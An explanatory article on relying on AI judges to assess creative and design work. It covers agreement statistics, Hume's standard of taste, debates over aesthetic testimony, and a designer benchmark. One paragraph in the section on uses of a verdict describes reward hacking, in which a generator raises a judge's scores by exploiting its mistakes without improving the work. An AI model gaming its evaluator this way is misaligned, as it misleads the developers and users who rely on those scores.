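# Relying on AI assessments of the quality of creative and design work

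## AI judges of creative work and what it means to rely on them

An AI judge is a model that scores, ranks or criticises a piece of work. Such judges now assess short stories, posters, app interfaces, advertisements and early-stage business ideas, and people act on the results when they choose a design, turn down a submission, pay a supplier or train another model. The overseer is the person who receives the judge's verdict and is answerable for the decision. Creative work has no correct answer against which the overseer can check a verdict, so researchers usually compare the judge's verdicts with people's. The result depends heavily on how they make the comparison and which people they ask.

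### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that scores work using a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) gives a rubric for the "logicality" of stories, with a scale from 1 for a story full of absurdities to 5 for one that obeys common sense throughout. A good absurdist story would score badly on it, because a rubric already contains a view of what good work is. The paper also compares a bare request for a quality score with a prompt that names the criterion and with a full rubric. Across eight collections of text, the extra detail raised the correlation with human ratings by 4% at most. The two story collections gained more, from 0.23 to 0.32 in one and from 0.19 to 0.34 in the other, but these correlations are still weak, and the models date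 from 2024 or earlier.

A reward model is a model that developers train on human preferences until it outputs a single number for any work. The training data are pairs in which people preferred one work to the other. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Here sA and sB are the scores of the two works. The chance that a person prefers A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training penalises the model whenever it scores the rejected work close to or above the preferred one. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained judges of short stories this way in *LitBench*.

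The formula's predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own. Adding 100 to every score would leave every prediction the same. The formula also places all works on a single scale. Suppose half the readers love story A and dislike B, while the other half feel the reverse. The best-fitting scores for A and B are then equal, as they would be if everyone found both stories equally dull, so the scores can't show whether readers disagree or are indifferent.

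A model can also write criticism that points to weaknesses and suggests changes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a judge's result from its explanation and from its feedback on how to improve the work. An overseer can check each written remark against the work, which a bare number doesn't allow. However, a persuasive critique is weak evidence for the verdict attached to it. In the research the paper reviews, asking a model for its reasons often brought its scores closer to human ones, but none of those studies tested whether the stated reasons had produced the score.

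### Four uses of a verdict

When the AI's verdict is a second opinion, the overseer has already looked at the work. A mistaken verdict wastes some of the overseer's time and sometimes leads them to abandon a sound first judgement.

When an AI judge is the first filter, rejecting a strong entry is a worse error than passing a weak one. If the judge cuts 500 competition entries to 50, a weak entry that gets through wastes one reading, but a strong entry that it rejects might have won, and nobody learns of the mistake because nobody reads the rejected entries.

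When an AI judge makes the final decision, no later stage can catch its errors, so a mistake can lose the better maker the commission and leave the client with a worse design. When the judge is used in training, developers adjust a generator to earn higher scores from it. The judge's random errors tend to average out over many examples, but the generator learns to cater to its consistent ones. In the worst case, the generator raises its scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes without improving the work, which is known as reward hacking.

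An AI judge has to be tested on the kind of decision it will be used for. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Over the whole set, its scores correlated 0.47 with the reference scores, a figure many teams would accept. Yet picking the top-scoring answer for each prompt captured only 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have achieved. Much of the 0.47 correlation arose because some prompts drew better answers than others. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge used so few distinct scores that two thirds of the pairs tied. Asking the model to compare two answers directly raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61% on a matched set of pairs, though the set included some very easy ones and Landesberg found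 less consistent gains with four candidates. These were chatbot answers, but a manager choosing among four posters for one client faces the same problem, since knowing which briefs produce good posters doesn't help with that choice.

### Reliance and overreliance

Relying on an AI judge means acting on its verdict without forming an independent judgement of the work. This is not wrong in itself, and may be unavoidable when there are thousands of submissions. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A hurried person may follow a system while doubting it. Overreliance means following a wrong verdict when the overseer could have discovered the error. An overseer who could not have discovered it may have been unlucky or used a poor judge, but did not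 overrely in this sense.

Experimenters usually measure overreliance by having people make a decision, see the AI's advice and then decide again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) classifies people as overrelying if they start out right but switch after receiving wrong advice. People who start out wrong and reject correct advice are underrelying. Counting how often people side with the AI would mix good switches with bad ones, so *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

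The design suits studying AI as a second opinion. It is less suited to studying AI as a filter or final decision-maker, because participants first make an independent judgement, which an overseer who relies on the AI skips. The design also needs a right answer, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance is harder to detect in creative decisions because they lack one. A verdict on a poster can be wrong only by some standard. In nearly all the research, that standard is a reference panel, the people whose ratings or choices researchers test the AI judge against.

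### Panels, agreement and rank

In 1982, long before AI judges, the psychologist Teresa Amabile published a method for building panels of human judges, called the consensual assessment technique. It avoids the problem of defining creativity by treating a product as creative "to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is creative", where appropriate observers are people who know the field. *A scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) describes the procedure. Researchers collect works that people made for the same or a similar task. Judges with experience in the field then rate the works relative to one another, working alone, without training and in different random orders. The researchers calculate how consistent the ratings are, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, and by custom accept them only above 0.70. When Amabile asked different groups to rate children's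 collages, consistency was 0.88 among art teachers and 0.73 among psychologists.

Coefficients of agreement among judges rise with the number of judges. In one study that Cseh and Jeffries review, 106 college students rating some 200 poems reached 0.94, against 0.83 for ten poets. With ten students, the figure fell to 0.53. A large panel can look nearly unanimous because averaging hides the disagreement. The instructions given to judges matter too. *A CAT with caveats*, a study of sixteen professional graphic designers and 60 artworks, found higher consistency among designers told to disregard technical execution.

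The simplest way to test a judge against a panel is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons in which both pick the same work. Random guessing between two works would produce 50% agreement, so 75% is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa expresses this by subtracting chance agreement from the observed rate and dividing by the largest possible gain over chance: (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and reports that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of human comparisons between chatbot answers, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for 50% chance agreement would lower 85% only to 0.70. Ties probably account for much of the remaining drop, because the 85% leaves out every pair that people called a draw.

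For longer lists, researchers use rank correlation, which is 1 when the judge and panel put the works in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order reverses the other. Kendall's version is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 75% agreement gives 0.5 if there are no ties. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) cites a study of a simple creativity test in which an AI judge's correlation with people was 0.49, while people's correlation with one another was only 0.39. Another study found a correlation of 0.31 on complex, multi-step creative problems. That figure is a Pearson correlation, which is usually higher than Kendall's on the same data, so the real drop is probably larger than the one from 0.49 to 0.31.

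### The human ceiling

It may seem odd that a machine should agree with people better than they agree among themselves. Some invented figures make it less so. Suppose two readers compare pairs of stories and pick the same one 80% of the time. Suppose also that there is a majority taste, that each reader matches it with the same probability q, and that their errors, meaning their departures from it, are independent. They agree when both match the majority or both depart from it:

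q² + (1 − q)² = 0.80, which gives q ≈ 0.89

Now take a perfect judge of the majority taste and test it against a single reader's labels. It will agree only 89% of the time, because the reader departs from the majority on the other 11% of pairs. That is the human ceiling, the highest agreement a judge could reach given how often people disagree. For a judge with an observed rate of 75%, let p be the chance that it is right about the majority taste. If its errors are independent of the reader's as well, then

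0.89p + 0.11(1 − p) = 0.75, which gives p ≈ 0.82

So the judge is right about the majority taste about 82% of the time, more often than its raw score of 75% suggests. It still falls short of a second reader, who would score 80% on the same test. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), a study of ratings, distinguishes the level of a typical individual rater from the higher limit for an ideal model of the average rating. In the example above, these are 80% and 89%.

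All of this depends on the errors being independent. If readers were instead unanimous on 60% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, two readers would still agree 80% of the time, but no judge could agree with a reader more often than that. A judge that agreed with a reader 75% of the time would be right on about 92% of the clear pairs, and the other pairs would have no majority preference to match. Shared errors also distort the figure. If judge and reader both favor longer stories regardless of quality, they agree more often without the judge being any better. Distinguishing these cases requires several readers per pair.

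In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images against a reference explanation. Pairs of them gave the same label 58% of the time on average, while the AI judge matched the group's majority label 68% of the time. But the judge's chance-corrected agreement with each individual ranged from 0.53 to 0.58, compared with an average of 0.53 between the people themselves. On that evidence, the judge agreed with people roughly as well as another person would, and some of its apparent lead came from being compared with majority labels, which are less noisy than one person's labels.

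*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison between AI judges and humans fairer by removing each human from the panel in turn and scoring that person against the rest. On software texts such as code summaries, the best AI judges from earlier studies scored below the human baseline overall. One judge had seemed to outperform humans on the summaries that people disagreed about most, but a human put in the judge's place showed the same advantage. Newer models were not consistently better.

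*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a statistical test of whether a model may replace a human rater. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends it to panels whose members rated different items. The extended version repeatedly swaps one human rating for the model's and checks that agreement within the panel does not suffer. About 100 items are often enough, so many overseers could run the test. Passing shows that the model preserves what the raters' judgments have in common, which may be little where professionals' tastes legitimately differ.

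### Repeatable scores and valid scores

A judge is repeatable if it gives the same work the same score again, and valid if the score tracks the quality being judged. Random error makes a judge less repeatable, but systematic error can make it less valid without affecting repeatability. Norman and colleagues found a clear case of this in Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. It scored 0.992 for consistency across repeated runs, yet when it saw every pair in both orders, it chose the item in one position about 69% of the time. Several larger models had almost no such bias, and anyone can check for it by swapping the order. Validity in one task also transfers poorly to another. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, ranked fifth of the 21 judges at matching human preferences but second from last at recognising objectively correct answers.

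Chehbouni and colleagues object more fundamentally that the case for AI judges rests largely on correlation with human ratings, which are often poor measurements themselves because their instructions are vague and their criteria undefined. Better models don't fix that problem, although another part of the 2025 critique is now dated. It lists a preference for long answers among the known biases, but Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference in any of the judges they tested, at least with one standard comparison prompt.

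The most direct evidence comes from *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026), which used 1,600 news summaries that both three experts and five crowdworkers had rated. One AI judge's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the criterion, and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Carelessness among the crowdworkers does not explain the gap, because they agreed well with one another and the experts predicted their ratings no better than the judge did. A model 64 times larger than the smallest one tested agreed much more closely with the experts, but no more closely with the crowd. This is a single dataset, and the experts had seen each other's first-round scores, so the cause of the split remains open. Still, both panels would have passed the usual check for consistency. Two magazines could therefore test the same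 judge with careful panels and reach opposite conclusions, if one wanted to know what its subscribers will enjoy and the other what editors admire.

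## Hume's wine tasters and taking another's word on taste

Testing an AI judge against a panel makes sense only if the panel's taste is worth matching. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked whose taste should count and how anyone could tell. His best-known example is a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a large cask. Both call it good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. The other people there mock them both. Later somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

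A researcher who scored the two men by their agreement with the others present would have failed them both. The key found in the cask vindicated them because its presence did not depend on anyone's palate. Some remarks about creative work can be checked in a similar way. If an AI judge reports that a poster's date is too small to read from across the street, or that a character who died in chapter two speaks in chapter five, the overseer can check the poster or the chapters.

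The key found in the cask proves only that the men tasted what was there. It doesn't show that the wine was good, as both men also said, or how much a trace of leather should count against a wine. Each man also missed what the other noticed. Likewise, an AI judge could make ten accurate criticisms of a poster and still rank it wrongly, because it could overlook an eleventh fault or misjudge how the faults weigh against the merits.

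Hume accepted that beauty is a feeling and not a quality of the object, but he thought that some qualities naturally produce the feeling. He also thought that the tasters would have been just as discerning if nobody had emptied the cask, though their judgment would have been harder to defend. In criticism, he thought, principles of composition can serve the same purpose as the key found in the cask. Suppose a critic sees nothing wrong with a passage. His opponent states a principle, gives examples in which the critic himself feels its effect, and shows that it also applies to the passage. The critic must then admit that the fault lies in his own taste. This works only if he accepts the examples, and Hume regarded the principles as generalisations about what has pleased people everywhere. The quality of a rubric based on such principles is therefore limited by the quality of the record of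 human responses behind it.

### Hume's five marks of a true judge

Hume's true judge has delicacy, practice, experience of comparison, freedom from prejudice and good sense. Hume considered it a question of fact whether a person has these qualities, so one can also ask whether a machine has them. *The Algorithmic Eye*, an essay submitted to the online forum LessWrong, argues that language models may come closer to this ideal than any human critic has. The essay offers no experiments, but its claims are specific enough to check against Hume's text.

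Delicacy, for Hume, is the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. An overseer can test an AI judge for it, for instance by adding one clumsy sentence to a copy of a good story, like the key in Hume's wine barrel, and seeing whether the judge finds it. But Hume also wrote of "delicate sentiment", meaning that the critic feels the flaw as well as detecting it, and finding the sentence would not show that the AI feels anything.

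Hume thought a good critic needs practice, and *The Algorithmic Eye* points out that a model trains on far more literature than anyone could read in a lifetime. But Hume also wanted critics to return to the same work repeatedly, because he thought a first reading is hurried and some florid writing pleases at first but soon grows tiresome. Running a model ten times on the same poem produces ten first readings, unless each run includes the output of the earlier ones.

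Comparison matters because even a crude painting has some lustre of colour, and a person who has seen nothing better will admire it. Models have been trained on a huge range of work, but an overseer may still get better choices by asking for a direct comparison, as Landesberg did.

*The Algorithmic Eye* calls models impartial because they have no attachments to authors and no personal history. For Hume, freedom from prejudice also requires a critic to take up the standpoint of the audience that the work addresses, including its opinions and prejudices. The gap that Narayanan found between experts and crowdworkers suggests that this can be hard for a model. An overseer can tell the model whom a poster is for, but needs people from that audience to check whether the model judged it from their standpoint.

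A critic needs good sense to see how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose. This is the quality an AI judge has the best claim to, because working out whether a plot is consistent, or whether an advertisement makes clear what it is selling, takes reasoning rather than feeling.

Hume's standard of taste was the joint verdict of judges with all five marks, so no single judge can be the standard. Three models that learned from much the same text may agree because they share an error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent critics. Hume also thought some disagreements have no right answer. He gave the example of a reader who prefers Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and called such preferences innocent. Professional designers also differ in taste on some criteria, though they agree on others. When a difference is innocent,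 an AI judge can correctly predict what a particular reader will like, but there is no fact about which author is better.

### The dispute over aesthetic testimony

Even if an excellent judge exists, other people may not be entitled to adopt its verdicts as their own. Philosophers call this the problem of aesthetic testimony. They concentrate on pure testimony, which is a verdict given without reasons, as a score is. Pessimists hold that nobody can legitimately judge a work beautiful on another's word, while optimists think one can if the witness is suitable.

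Pessimists argue that to judge a work beautiful, a person must experience it or grasp what makes it beautiful. A bare verdict provides neither, so it can't ground the judgement. Optimists mostly dispute the requirement.

Immanuel Kant defended the view that people must judge beauty for themselves in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). His example is a young poet who is convinced that his poem is beautiful, whatever the public or his friends say. If he gives way, it is to win approval, and his judgement changes only later, when practice has sharpened his own taste. Kant also wrote that "a hundred voices all highly praising" a poem will not force a man's inner agreement if he doesn't find it beautiful. This is convincing as a claim about feeling but less so as a claim about evidence, because a poet with a hundred disappointed readers has some reason to suspect that he is wrong.

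In 1980 Richard Wollheim gave the requirement its standard form, the acquaintance principle. Judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and, "except within very narrow limits", one person cannot pass them to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) surveys the difficulties with this principle. People can often judge a painting to some extent from a good photograph, so the experience need not be of the work itself. They also seem entitled to believe that a lost work nobody alive has seen was beautiful. The entry is a careful survey, but Jon Robson, a leading optimist about such testimony, co-wrote it.

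Robert Hopkins, a pessimist, separates two explanations of what goes wrong when people take another's word on beauty. Testimony might not give them knowledge of beauty, or it might give them knowledge they ought not to use, because some norm other than the norms of evidence forbids forming the belief that way. Hopkins develops the second explanation. His critics reply that only norms of evidence govern belief, and that he has not said what the other norm is or why it applies to beauty but not to bus timetables.

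Nguyen's *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* (2020) gives a possible reason for such a norm by comparing appreciation to a game. Players try to win, but many play for the sake of the struggle. People who look at art likewise try to judge correctly, but Nguyen argues that the main value lies in looking, interpreting and rethinking. Taking an expert's word skips that activity, much like looking up the answer to a puzzle.

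Nguyen's example is Brandon, who tours museums with an audio guide. He studies every detail it mentions and accepts a judgement only once he sees the quality for himself. This satisfies the acquaintance principle, but he never decides where to look. An overseer who reads an AI critique first and then confirms each remark against the poster is in much the same position, because she hasn't searched for anything the critique leaves out. The usual reply to Nguyen is that hearing a verdict doesn't have to end anyone's engagement with a work and often prompts it.

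Aaron Meskin, an optimist, sees no special norm against taking another's word on beauty. He thinks witnesses about beauty are less reliable than other witnesses because snobbery makes some of them insincere and lack of education makes others incompetent. Rebecca Wallbank, who co-wrote the encyclopedia entry with Meskin, thinks the difficulty is that listeners can't tell which witnesses are reliable. If a critic's past verdicts match the listener's own, the two share a taste, but both may be wrong. An overseer who tests an AI judge on her own favourites has the same problem.

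Robson goes further than Meskin. According to a review of his book *Aesthetic Testimony* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he denies that testimony is a worse source of belief about beauty than about most other subjects, or a worse source than looking for oneself. He suspects that people take more of their aesthetic opinions from others than they realise. In *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, Robson finds a tension between two influential views of how to judge art, one of which treats a work's survival over time as the surest test of its value. Hume relied on that test when he noted that Homer, who pleased Athens and Rome, still pleased Paris and London, and anyone who learns of Homer's merit this way learns it from other people's admiration.

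If Meskin is right that unreliability is the only problem, good test results could make an AI judge's word acceptable. If Hopkins is right, even an AI judge with a perfect record couldn't entitle anyone to believe that a work is beautiful.

### Choosing a film, choosing a poster, praising a poem

Most overseers don't need that belief, because their job is to choose a work, not to appreciate it. The simplest case is a person who picks a film because a critic praised it, and who wastes an evening if the critic was wrong. Hopkins grants that testimony may motivate someone to watch a film, although some philosophers deny that it entitles them to believe the film is excellent. He explains this by saying that the norm doesn't apply while the viewer has to choose without having seen anything, and applies again once they have seen the film.

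A habit of following tips may do more harm. Cross, a philosopher at Texas State University, argues that people who lean too heavily on Netflix's or Spotify's recommendations explore less and lose some control over their own tastes. He thinks this happens mainly because the companies optimise these systems to captivate users, so his argument applies less strongly to a judge that nobody has optimised in this way. Madeleine Ransom and Errol Lord worry more generally that deference stops people from developing their taste, much as a calculator can stop a child from learning arithmetic. Both accept that deference can help a beginner.

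*The Uses of Aesthetic Testimony* (Nguyen, 2017) describes a close parallel to a designer who picks a client's poster by its AI score. A rich collector sees no beauty in a Turner painting but hangs it in his bedroom for life because experts admire it, which seems absurd. The head of a small museum, equally unmoved, acquires a Turner on the same advice, which seems sensible. Meskin's theory can't explain the contrast, since the experts are equally reliable in both cases. Nguyen explains that people hang in a bedroom what they find beautiful, and in a museum what merits being found beautiful. He argues that testimony can convey this merit even when it can't convey beauty. The argument rests on intuitions, and Nguyen concedes that some readers who accept the cases resist his talk of merit.

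Choosing a client's poster resembles the museum's Turner case, because the designer is choosing for other people and her own enjoyment is beside the point. The objections from acquaintance and autonomy are therefore much weaker, and the main question is whether the score is reliable for this audience and this kind of choice. The designer also owes the client reasons, which a bare score doesn't contain. A filmgoer can justify taking another's word because a film takes two hours to see, but anyone can look at four posters in a minute. The designer would have a similar justification if she had four hundred posters to judge.

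Declaring a poem beautiful without having read it is much harder to defend. The speaker can't say what makes the poem beautiful and has skipped the activity that Nguyen values. Many optimists also concede that something is wrong with the statement, even if the belief behind it is sound. Robson argues that the problem is that it falsely suggests the speaker has read the poem. His critics answer that a speaker can normally cancel such a suggestion, whereas adding "but I haven't read it" only makes the remark sound stranger.

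Someone relying on an AI judge can honestly say "an AI judge scored it highly", which reports a fact, or "it is probably good", which makes a prediction. Either would be enough for an editor deciding what to read next. A prize jury could likewise use scores to choose which poems to read. But if it then published a citation praising the beauty of a poem that none of its members had read, it would be claiming an appreciation that none of them had.

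### A witness that may have no experience

A critic who recommends a film has at least watched it. An AI judge processes a work, but it is an open question whether any AI system experiences anything, so suppose none does.

On one view, this means that an AI's verdict cannot count as testimony. When a friend calls a painting graceful, she passes on a judgement that she reached by seeing the grace. Frank Sibley wrote in 1965 that anyone who supposes aesthetic judgements can be made without aesthetic perception misunderstands what they are. By that standard, a judge that perceives no grace has made no aesthetic judgement, so the overseer has none to adopt. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) compares people's and language models' evaluations of images, on the premise that human aesthetic values develop through having a body while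 a model's come from text. If that premise is right, people and models could agree on familiar work but disagree on work whose effect is largely physical.

The opposing view is that only reliability matters. A chemical test could have detected the iron in Hume's wine without tasting anything. *The Algorithmic Eye* applies this view to criticism, arguing that a model has no feelings about poems but has learned from the record of which poems people quote and praise. On this account, an AI score is more like an instrument reading than a friend's opinion, and an overseer can act on it if someone has calibrated the model against people who do respond to the work.

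Rusnak (2025), in *Representing Beauty*, reports that models trained on different data and media represent aesthetic images more similarly than unaesthetic ones, and argues that this is because beauty has a real basis in physical form and culture. If he is right, a model could recognise beauty that no person had yet pointed out. But the similarity may instead arise because images that people admire follow familiar conventions, which different models would learn in similar ways. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need people to identify works that are beautiful but unconventional.

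For choosing a poster, the instrument view seems sufficient, since the designer needs a prediction of how others will respond, not someone to share the appreciation with. Sibley's objection still applies to the jury's citation, because its words claim an experience. The instrument view also implies that the score is least reliable for work in a new style, because the judge is calibrated on past human responses and few people have responded to anything like it.

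## The Human Creativity Benchmark: where professional designers agree and disagree

Anyone who treats an AI score as a measurement has to decide whose responses to calibrate it against, and those people may disagree. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) had professional designers judge AI-generated work and looked at where their verdicts matched (this is Aspen Hopkins, not the philosopher Robert Hopkins). The researchers call criteria "convergent" when professionals tend to agree on them and "divergent" when tastes legitimately differ. Their main claim is that combining both kinds into one quality score discards the most useful information.

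All five authors list Contra, a network for freelance creatives, as their affiliation, and one is also at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The evaluators came from the same network. Contra tells its members that their votes help shape data used to train and refine generative models, so the company gains if developers decide that professional taste is worth collecting. The data may be sound, but the claim that disagreement is valuable needs more checking than if it came from a disinterested source.

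### What the designers did

The study used 28 evaluators from 13 countries and 93 prompts adapted from professionals' own work. The prompts covered landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. They also covered three stages of a job: ideation, in which a designer looks for a promising direction; mockup, in which she develops it; and refinement, in which she makes small corrections to nearly finished work.

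Four AI models answered each prompt. An evaluator saw the results side by side in pairs, without the models' names, and picked the one she preferred from each of the six pairs. She then rated each result from 1 to 5 on prompt adherence (whether it did what the brief asked), usability (whether a professional could use it in this campaign) and visual appeal. Hopkins and colleagues report 5,940 choices, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written comments. The dataset they released has different totals, including 3,174 choices and 2,247 comments. Each kind of work had only five or six evaluators.

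One advertising image from the ideation stage shows what the team means by divergence. One reviewer called it "editorial and stylish" and compared it to luxury fashion photography, while another found it "super heavy" and thought it looked cheap. Its usability ratings ran from 2 to 5, and its visual appeal ratings from 1 to 4. For the same brief, reviewers all gave a different model's image the same rating for prompt adherence, and their comments were all favourable.

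### Agreement by stage and by criterion

Hopkins and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. Kendall's W describes how similarly a group ranks the same items. Suppose five designers rank four images from 1 to 4, and someone adds up the ranks that each image receives. If the designers agree completely, the totals are 5, 10, 15 and 20, and W is 1. If every total is 12.5, W is 0. In general

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

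where m is the number of designers, n is the number of images and S is the sum of the squared distances between the totals and their mean. Small panels flatter this measure. Five people ranking at random produce an average W of 1/m, or 0.2, because random totals rarely come out equal. The average correlation between two designers' rankings, (mW − 1)/(m − 1), removes the effect. The paper gives W by stage for two kinds of work, and the table adds the correlations it implies if five designers stand behind each ranking.

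| | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images, W | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Advertising images, implied correlation | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Landing pages, W | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |
| Landing pages, implied correlation | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Designers agreed more about advertising images as the work neared completion, and their comments shifted toward typography, which rose from 3% of mentions in ideation to about 34% in refinement. They agreed less about landing pages as the work progressed. In ideation, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, won 80% of its comparisons. By refinement, all four models were producing pages that worked, with average ratings between 3.9 and 4.4 on every criterion, and evaluators increasingly explained their choices as personal preference.

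So agreement depends on the candidates as well as the criterion. Designers agree when some of the work has visible faults, but judge by taste when none of it does. An AI judge could therefore match designers well on pages of mixed quality but be of little help in choosing from a shortlist of four good ones, when an overseer is most likely to want a second opinion.

The other measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when agreement is no better than chance, and negative when there is more disagreement than expected by chance. Hopkins and colleagues report 60 values, one for each model at each stage of each kind of work. The values range from −0.134 to 0.770. About half are below 0.15, and twelve are negative.

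These alphas look very low, but a low alpha by itself is poor evidence that evaluators' tastes diverge. For landing pages in ideation, the four alphas lie between −0.06 and 0.08, although W was at its highest there. A likely reason is that each alpha covers a single model's pages. If those pages are all about equally good, their quality varies too little for alpha to show agreement, even when the evaluators agree completely that another model's pages are worse.

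In their main comparison, Hopkins and colleagues report that designers consistently agreed more on prompt adherence than on visual appeal. They give agreement coefficients by stage and by model but not by criterion, so it is hard to judge how large the difference was. The criteria also overlapped. By the refinement stage, usability and visual appeal had a correlation of 0.818, which suggests that designers who liked the look of something also tended to call it usable.

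For a companion dataset, *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two groups of five designers rank AI-generated graphic designs on nine criteria. Shared preference was roughly twice as high for typography and spatial accuracy as for colour harmony. This supports the distinction between convergent and divergent criteria, but the evidence is not independent, because the designers were recruited through Contra and two of the benchmark's authors also worked on *TASTE*.

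### Taste, carelessness or an unclear question

Researchers usually treat disagreement among raters as error, and remove it by majority vote or by having the raters talk until they agree. Hopkins and colleagues argue that this makes sense only if there is a correct answer for the raters to approximate. There is no correct mood for an advertisement, so a majority vote discards the minority's taste. They conclude that developers should make models dependable on criteria where designers agree and adjustable on criteria where designers disagree.

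The reply is good if the disagreement reflects taste, but low agreement can't establish that, because other problems can also cause it. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers and distinguished five kinds of problem. A designer may be tired and misapply the instructions (error). The instructions may not settle what "usability" covers (ambiguity). A still image of an app may not show whether its menu works (impossibility). Designers may hold different values (subjectivity), or the panel may contain the wrong people for the purpose (identity). Only subjectivity fits the benchmark's argument, and an organiser who mistakes one problem for another will apply the wrong remedy.

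Carelessness is the easiest explanation for disagreement to rule out, by asking people to rate the same work twice. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women, mostly psychology students, rate 100 abstract paintings in two sessions a week apart. Two different people's ratings correlated only about 0.2, but a person's two sets of ratings correlated 0.71 on average, which is higher than careless raters would have achieved.

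Leder and colleagues also used the repeat ratings to calculate how much of taste is private. Among participants rating by their own taste, the variance was 0.46 from some paintings being more popular than others and 1.34 from individuals' stable liking or disliking of particular paintings. The private share was therefore 1.34 / (1.34 + 0.46), or 74%, compared with 36% for faces. Even so, the paintings' average scores had a consistency of 0.92, far above the customary 0.70.

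The judgments of designers assessing an advertisement against a brief probably have more in common than those of students looking at abstract art. Hopkins and colleagues would have needed repeat ratings to measure how much the designers' judgments have in common, and they describe none. Such checks are also rare in research on language processing. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of over 80,000 papers in that field, of which 56 reported one.

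Even repeat ratings wouldn't catch an unclear criterion, because a designer who takes "usable" to mean "I would use it" will give the same answer next week. In TASTE, designers also marked whether each image contained nothing, something minor or something major that the prompt hadn't called for. They agreed slightly less on this than on their rankings, although it sounds easier to check than preference. Alpha was 0.141 in one group and 0.165 in the other, compared with 0.19 for the rankings. On more than half the images, the raters split only between "no" and "minor", and the vague boundary between those categories is a better explanation there than taste.

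One remedy is to show raters where they disagree. *ToxiREX* (2026) did this with people labelling toxic comments. At first, they gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their mistakes and set aside differing answers that they accepted as equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question, and most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. The two reviewers of the advertising image might likewise have found that they both thought it heavy, but only one of them disliked that.

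The small samples also make it hard to distinguish agreement from chance. When five designers rank a single set of four images, W has to reach about 0.52 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Averages over several prompts are steadier, but Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that the number of participants limits the statistical significance of their results. Zhu and colleagues tested for chance more thoroughly. They calculated exactly what random rankings by five people would look like, then compared the designers' rankings with these on three measures: the correlation between designers, the size of majorities, and how often majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. For every criterion, the designers' rankings differed from random on at least two of the three measures. The designers agreed about as much as people do when ranking sushi or films, and less than people do when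 judging the quality of photographic images.

These results are good evidence that designers share some standards and fair evidence that they also differ in taste, but they don't justify treating any particular disagreement in the benchmark as legitimate. The evaluators' written comments are the best guide to which disagreements are, since a complaint about unreadable text is a different kind of judgment from a wish for more "sense of life".

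### Whose taste a score represents

On criteria where professional designers tend to agree, a single AI score can reflect a standard most of them would recognise, provided the AI judge can detect the faults. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that an AI judge came closest to people's ratings on whether an image matched its prompt, but was too lenient about unreadable text and misaligned layouts, which people consistently noticed. An AI judge can therefore miss some faults that designers would agree on.

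On a divergent criterion, designers share no common standard, so a score has to reflect one person's taste, one group's taste or some average. The type of average also matters. For brand images in ideation, GPT Image 1.5 won 63% of its pairwise comparisons and Gemini 3 Image won 49%, yet Gemini's images seem to have come first more often, 38% of the time against 33%. (The paper also calls these figures win rates, but they add up to 100% across the four models, as shares of first places would.) Uneven quality could explain this as easily as divided taste. Either way, a judge trained to predict pairwise choices would favour GPT Image 1.5, while one trained to predict first choices would favour Gemini 3 Image.

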